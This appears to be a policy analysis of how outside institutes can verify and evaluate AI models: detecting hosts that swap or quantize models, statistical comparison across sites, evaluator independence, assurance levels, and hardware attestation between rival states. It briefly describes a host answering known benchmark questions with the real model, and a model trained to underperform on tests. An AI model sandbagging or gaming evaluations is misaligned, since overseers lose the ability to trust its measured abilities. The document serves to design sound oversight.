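The partner institute still has to find out whether its host served the advertised model. Asking the model what it is won't settle this. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave only their family and developer, not their size or precision. A host can also instruct a model to identify itself as a different one.

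A better method is to compare many of the host's answers with answers from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that works as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from the trusted copy and ten from the host, with the same settings.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and count how often they match.
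3. Add the average number of matches between two trusted answers to the average between two host answers, then subtract twice the average between a trusted answer and a host answer. With averages of 10, 11 and 8, the result is 10 + 11 − 16 = 5. If both sources run the same model, it should be close to zero.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 5 or more, the two sources probably differ.

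In simulations with reduced precision and hidden watermarks, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every check, but the researchers say they didn't share the work with any host before publication.

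A host that fails the test isn't necessarily serving a worse model. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance between two hosts explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the answers sampled.

A dishonest host can also make itself harder to catch by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known benchmark questions and answering those with the real one, as Cai and colleagues describe. Reduced precision is especially hard to detect. Cai's team trained text classifiers to tell original models from 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Gao's test rarely detected an 8-bit version of the smaller model it was tried on.

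*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many questions an auditor needs to ask to detect a host that uses a different model for only some answers. If the host substitutes a share ε of its answers, and the auditor can detect each substitute with probability q, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) questions to keep the chance of missing the substitution down to δ. With ε = 10%, q = 20% and δ = 5%, that is 3.0/0.02, or about 150 questions. But q depends on the model and the prompt, so an auditor can't know it in advance.

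*API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes honest hosts that use different settings from hosts that substitute another model. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. A different temperature or standing instruction shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces some answers that stay unusual at any temperature.

Log-probabilities would make the comparison much more sensitive, but not every service provides them. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic's returned none.

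All these comparisons need a trusted copy of the model. For an open model, anyone can get one by downloading the developer's files. For a closed model, an outside evaluator can compare the API's answers only with its earlier ones, which wouldn't reveal a model that was wrong from the start. An enclave that attests to a hash of the weights could provide a trusted reference. The institute should use harmless, unpublished prompts for these checks, so that the host can't recognise them and learns nothing about the real test.

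### Whether the difference is more than chance

Suppose the host passes and both institutes used the same settings. They still have to explain why one got 70% and the other 64%. Each site used 200 independent questions, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) = 0.047, or about 4.7 percentage points.

The 6-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. If the venues made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. But the result doesn't show that the venues are equivalent. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the partner's set-up could be greatly understating the model's ability.

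The institutes can calculate in advance how many questions they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level, each site needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.36)/0.06² ≈ 960 questions.

Few private biology tests are that long, because specialists have to write every question. The institutes can manage with far fewer questions if both use the same ones and compare the answers one by one. The model gets most questions right at both sites or wrong at both, so only the rest affect the gap between sites. Suppose that out of 200 shared questions, the model answers 20 correctly only at the first site and 8 correctly only at the second. The gap is still 12/200, or 6 points, but its standard error is now √(28 − 12²/200)/200, or about 2.6 points. If the site made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven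 only about 4% of the time.

If the two sites disagreed on questions at the same rate, about 300 shared questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. The institute's biology test has 300 questions, so it would be just long enough. More questions would be needed if the model often changed its answers at random, because the sites would then disagree more. Running each question several times and comparing the averages would reduce this effect.

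Both calculations assume the questions are independent. If 30 of them concerned one pathogen, the model might get nearly all of those right or nearly all wrong, and the real uncertainty would be larger. If the venues share questions, both also have to keep them secret.

### Settings that a report should state

A reader needs the following details to compare a result with one from another venue:

- **Model:** the exact version, the precision, and a hash of the weights if the evaluator has them. The report should also say how the evaluator checked that it was testing this model.
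- **Host:** who ran the model, on which chips, with which serving software, and on which dates.
- **Safeguards:** which filters and standing instructions were active, and whether the developer had trained the model to refuse.
- **Sampling:** the temperature, other randomness settings, reasoning effort and number of runs per question.
- **Harness:** its version, the tools and internet access it provided, and what it let the model remember.
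- **Budget:** limits on tokens, time and attempts, how the evaluator counted tokens, and how many runs reached a limit.
- **Questions:** the version of the test, the number of questions, the language, who translated them, and any the evaluator left out.
- **Prompts:** the full wording and worked examples, or a description if they are secret, and how much time the evaluator spent improving them.
- **Grading:** who or what graded the answers, the instructions, how the software extracted answers, and how often automated and human graders disagreed.
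- **Errors:** whether the evaluator repeated failed requests, excluded them or counted them as wrong answers.
- **Uncertainty:** the standard error and, where secrecy allows, the result for each question, so that another site can compare them one by one.

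## Choosing a venue whose results others will accept

A full list of settings helps other people repeat a test, but it gives them no reason to trust the evaluator. The choice of venue can damage that trust if it makes the test unfair to one developer, makes the evaluator depend on the company it is judging, or prevents outsiders from checking the result.

These problems can occur separately. Suppose the European institute tests one company's model through an API with the filters on and another's in an enclave with the filters off. Even if the models were identical and the institute honest, the second would probably look more dangerous. If the institute instead spent 20 days at each company's premises, it would treat the companies equally but depend on their goodwill. If it ran the tests on its own locked machines, it would not need anyone's goodwill, but readers would have to take its word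 for the scores.

Outsiders can check some results even if the questions stay secret. The institute could store the model's answers and let a partner examine the grades for 30 of its 300 questions, chosen at random, so that the partner would see only a tenth of the test. If the institute had misreported 10% of its results, the sample would contain at least one false result about 96% of the time. This fits the advice of Canada's innovation department (ISED), whose *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators document their methods, configurations and uncertainty, but withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test.

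### Who pays and employs the evaluator

Evaluators who depend on a developer's money may go easy on it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in a developer or later take a job there.

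AEF-1 is a standard and checklist meant to guard against such conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR and SecureBio were among the first to use it. The standard bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes these provisions and argues that they are full of loopholes.

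For example, one question on the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. The answer can be no even if a tester left the company last month or is waiting for a job offer from it. METR answered no for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job at the company. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but a reader who relied on the checklist answer would have missed them.

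AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prohibit a developer from controlling an organisation that evaluates its competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessments. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

AEF-1 could easily close its gap on recent and future jobs. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and AEF-1 could use a similar period and ask about pending offers. Banning everyone with such a tie would shrink the pool of evaluators, because many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. American heart associations let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations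 it affects. Similarly, an evaluator with a tie could help run a test but have no say in its conclusions.

Disclosure doesn't remove the pressure on an evaluator that wants the developer to invite it back. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), therefore asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also says that payment must never depend on the findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of the forum's members grew with money from the effective altruism movement, whose donors have particular views about AI risk. A group that shares its donors' worries could still measure a model correctly, but it might neglect some dangers when choosing what to measure.

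Employees who talk to evaluators may need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

The EU AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) says the work covers evaluators engaged by developers but not the experts the Commission can appoint under Article 92. A good score therefore wouldn't guarantee the institute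 an appointment under that article.

### Who controls the test and the report

Readers of a result should also ask:

- **Who picked the model version?** If the developer chose alone, it could have submitted its safest version.
- **Who could stop the run?** The report should state how many runs began, how many finished, and who stopped the others, so that nobody can quietly end a test that is going badly.
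- **Who could edit or block the report?** The forum's letter accepts redactions if they have a time limit and protect critical interests, such as security or customers' information.
- **Who holds the logs?** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes and records can undermine the assessment. If the evaluator can't keep full records, an independent body could store a sealed copy.
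- **Whose law applies?** The country that hosts the computers may be able to stop the test or demand the records. The evaluator's own country may have different rules on what it must publish.
- **Did rivals face the same terms?** The evaluator should offer every developer the same questions, safeguards settings, time and computing budget, and say who refused.

The right to publish is the most important of these terms because it lets an evaluator tell readers when another was unfair, for example if the developer supplied an old version of the model or stopped half the runs.

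### How much confidence a result can give

The purpose of an outside test affects how much it should reassure the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three purposes. In confirmation, outsiders repeat or review the developer's tests. In robustness testing, they apply their own methods, as the institute would with its biology questions. In supplementation, they add expertise or staff to the developer's internal work, which may make the model safer without giving the public an independent assessment.

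The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary". The evaluators' letter asks for the same access as senior employees who do comparable work. The Forum's principle is reasonable for the biology test, because the institute can list what it needs in advance. It works badly for a review of the whole company, because an outsider can't ask for a document that nobody has mentioned. The Forum also says that internal staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the testing team, but even if those staff do good work, they are still employed by the company.

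Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Each level includes the access of the previous one. AALs are separate from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 scale, which describes what an evaluator can access. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
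|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few weeks to a few months | At least several months | Several years | Continuous |
| Cost | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access to models | Outputs of several versions, chain of thought, logits, a switch for the filters | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, removal of all safeguards | White-box access to all models, training data, detailed computing records | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure |
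| Access to the company | Written statements, organisation chart, key staff | Safety documents, decision records, incident reports, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams, with short-notice inspections |
| Methods | Private tests and limited attacks on safeguards | Repeating some company tests, looking for deliberate underperformance, checking that customers get the tested model | Constant automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Chip attestation, destructive tests of sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers |
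| Can detect | Dangers that standard tests reveal, basic safeguard failures | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Can miss | Abilities that are hard to draw out, any deliberate concealment | Problems in areas not sampled, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | Very sophisticated deception, compromised monitoring or chips | Completely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in cryptography |
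| Auditors | One organisation or small team that discloses conflicts | Accredited organisations with cooling-off periods and varied income | Several accredited organisations that the developer doesn't pay, under an oversight body | Accredited organisations, probably with government involvement |
| Ready | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Many of these researchers work for organisations that could carry out the audits, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. But they acknowledge that under AAL-1 the auditor still relies heavily on the company's statements and the conclusions quickly go out of date.

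They also warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's correct finding about one part of a company doesn't hold for the whole. For example, the flagship product may be safe while a customer has a special version with weaker filters. A safe API also offers little protection if thieves can steal the weights from a poorly secured research server.

The biology test would give roughly AAL-1 assurance, even with grey-box access, because it covers only one model and one danger and lasts 20 business days. The institute could truthfully report that it found no sign this version could help a novice with the tasks it tested, but it could not conclude from this that the developer is safe.

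### Whether one government will accept another's tests

Even a careful result may not persuade a foreign government. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, says governments don't want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. A foreign tester may also lack a government's secret information about threats. The tester and the government can have different aims too. NIST says that CAISI joined international work on testing partly to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government with other aims may distrust CAISI's choice of tests, even if the measurements are right.

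If every government ran its own tests, developers would face many overlapping demands, and countries without the money or expertise would have no results. Scale AI, which won a contract to test models for the American institute, argues that building government testing infrastructure would be slow and expensive. It hoped to offer its service to other countries' institutes and would profit from doing so, but its point about cost is reasonable.

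One compromise is to use a network of institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the joint tests of Llama and other models under an earlier name, has nine countries and the EU as members, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, according to DSIT (2025), the British technology department. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which UK AISI expects to make results easier to compare. Each government can then repeat the part of a test it doubts most instead of starting again.

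Some people would prefer one trusted host country. Granados Hernández argues for London because UK AISI has skilled staff, agreements with leading developers and good relations with both Washington and Brussels. It also publishes methods on Inspect, its open-source testing platform, so foreign experts can examine them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

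Britain is a less convincing neutral host because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, so China would have little reason to trust it with secrets. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, described the American partnership as "very robust", but AISI lost early access to several American models in September. He doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards.

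Other hosts would struggle to match AISI's skill and to protect weights from foreign intelligence services. They would also need the developers' consent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that experienced auditors are concentrated in well-resourced countries. Kenya is the network's only African member. An enclave could make hosting easier because the host could not read the weights or questions, but the enclave would still need guards whom both sides trusted.

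The network therefore looks more practical than a single host, because if one institute loses access, another may still be able to run the test. But an American order barring all foreign users would shut out every member except CAISI, and the network can't overrule it.

### Testing between rival states

Rival states can already test each other's published models without permission, as CAISI has done with Chinese ones. Bradley can imagine them sharing warnings too, for example about a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon. Such warnings would be a sensible place to start, since neither government gains if terrorists get that help. Cooperating on cyber tests would be harder, because each side may want to hide how well its models can attack the other.

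Closed models would require much more trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers it extremely difficult to find an inspector whom all the major powers would accept. It instead proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes everything entering and leaving the chip. This processor would sign statements about what the chip had done, for example that a model scored below an agreed limit on a dangerous-capability test. Neither state would have to show the other its weights. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys.

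Both states would need to inspect the design and monitor the factories that make the devices. The cases would have to withstand attacks by a government with unlimited time and physical possession of the chip. Today's enclaves don't meet that standard, since researchers have broken some of them with cheap equipment. The proposal's supporters are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

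A secure chip also wouldn't reveal that a model's owner had trained it to do badly on tests, or that a model was running on undeclared chips elsewhere. AAL-4 is meant to deal with such cheating. Brundage and colleagues suggest using it to check cooperation between the United States and China, with surprise inspections and auditors from more than one country. Inspectors would destroy some chips to look for tampering. If a state had altered 1% of a large stock, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip, though they would still have to recognise the alteration.

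To test each other's models, the two governments would need an agreed limit on how dangerous a model may be, chips that both sides trust, a full count of each side's computing power and a right to inspect. They would also have to decide in advance what happens if a model exceeds the limit. A narrow biology test could be a useful trial, because it could be set up to show each side only whether the other's model passed.

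### The European institute's choice

The table applies the five venues to the institute's secret biology test and the closed American model.

| Venue | Access | Secrecy | Law | Cost | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Answers, with filters off if the developer agrees | The developer can read the questions | An American order could end foreign access | Low | Readers must trust the developer about the version and logging |
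| Developer's premises | The best access to documents and staff | Questions still run on the developer's machines | The testers' nationalities matter | Travel and weeks of staff time | Strong evidence, but the host may redact it |
| Institute's machines | Everything | Excellent for the questions, risky for the weights | Sending the weights abroad may need a licence | High, for chips and engineering | Independent, but outsiders must trust the institute |
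| Secure enclave | Answers and agreed internal signals | Protects both sides if the system is sound | Simplest in the United States, though an order could still stop it | Modest for computing, high for preparation | A signed record that others can check |
| Site of restricted data | Whatever the model's owner permits | Questions stay at a secure site, and the weights need protection there | Weights may still cross a border | High | Few outsiders can enter to check |

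The institute should choose an enclave on machines in the United States, rented from a cloud company with no stake in the developer. This rules out some obvious hosts, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. The developer would load a helpful-only version of the model it plans to release. The institute would launch the enclave and so could also turn it off. It would also check the chip maker's signature itself.

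The enclave should encrypt the answers so that only the institute can read them. If lawyers think exporting the answers is risky, the scoring program can grade them inside the enclave and release only scores. Automated graders make mistakes, so the institute should first run the same questions on an open model, on its own machines, and have its specialists check the program's grades. This would also give the institute a baseline.

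If the model fitted on eight chips, the computing would cost the institute about $2,850, roughly 1% of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. At ten seconds per answer, 100 runs of all 300 questions would take 83 hours, or 89 with a 7% slowdown, and the estimate is for 89 hours at $32 an hour. A model several times larger would cost more to run, but the institute would still spend most of its money on skilled staff and lawyers.

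The institute should pay this bill itself and give the developer 30 business days to request redactions, but no veto. It would keep the answers, the attestation and the hash of the weights, and ask the developer to confirm in writing how the helpful-only version relates to the released model. It should then offer other developers the same test.

The main doubt is whether the developer can do this. Google's trial used a small model, and the most capable models may need several machines. If the developer can't or won't run its model in an enclave that the institute can verify, the institute should switch to the API. A weaker result before release would probably be more useful than a perfect one months afterwards. The institute would ask the developer to turn off filters and logging, send only the 150 questions it could most easily replace, and keep the rest for a later model.

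If the questions were classified, the institute would still choose an enclave, but one at its own secure site. This arrangement might need the US government's consent as well as the developer's.

### A published Chinese model and a hospital's diagnostic model

For a published Chinese model such as GLM-5.2, the institute should download the weights and run them on its own machines, disconnected from the internet. Anyone can download the same files and try other questions, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on the institute. To compare GLM-5.2 with the American helpful-only model, the institute should first remove GLM-5.2's refusals, because otherwise the comparison would favour the Chinese model on safety. The institute should choose a different venue only if it wants to evaluate Z.ai's online chatbot.

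A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic model works on its own patients should run the model inside the hospital, as in MedPerf's original design. It should report the number of patients and have a second doctor check a sample of the labels. If the hospital helped build the model or would earn money from its sales, another hospital should run the test on its own patients. If the developer refuses to hand over a readable copy of the model, the hospital could use an enclave, provided it has a legal basis for sending encrypted scans to the host.
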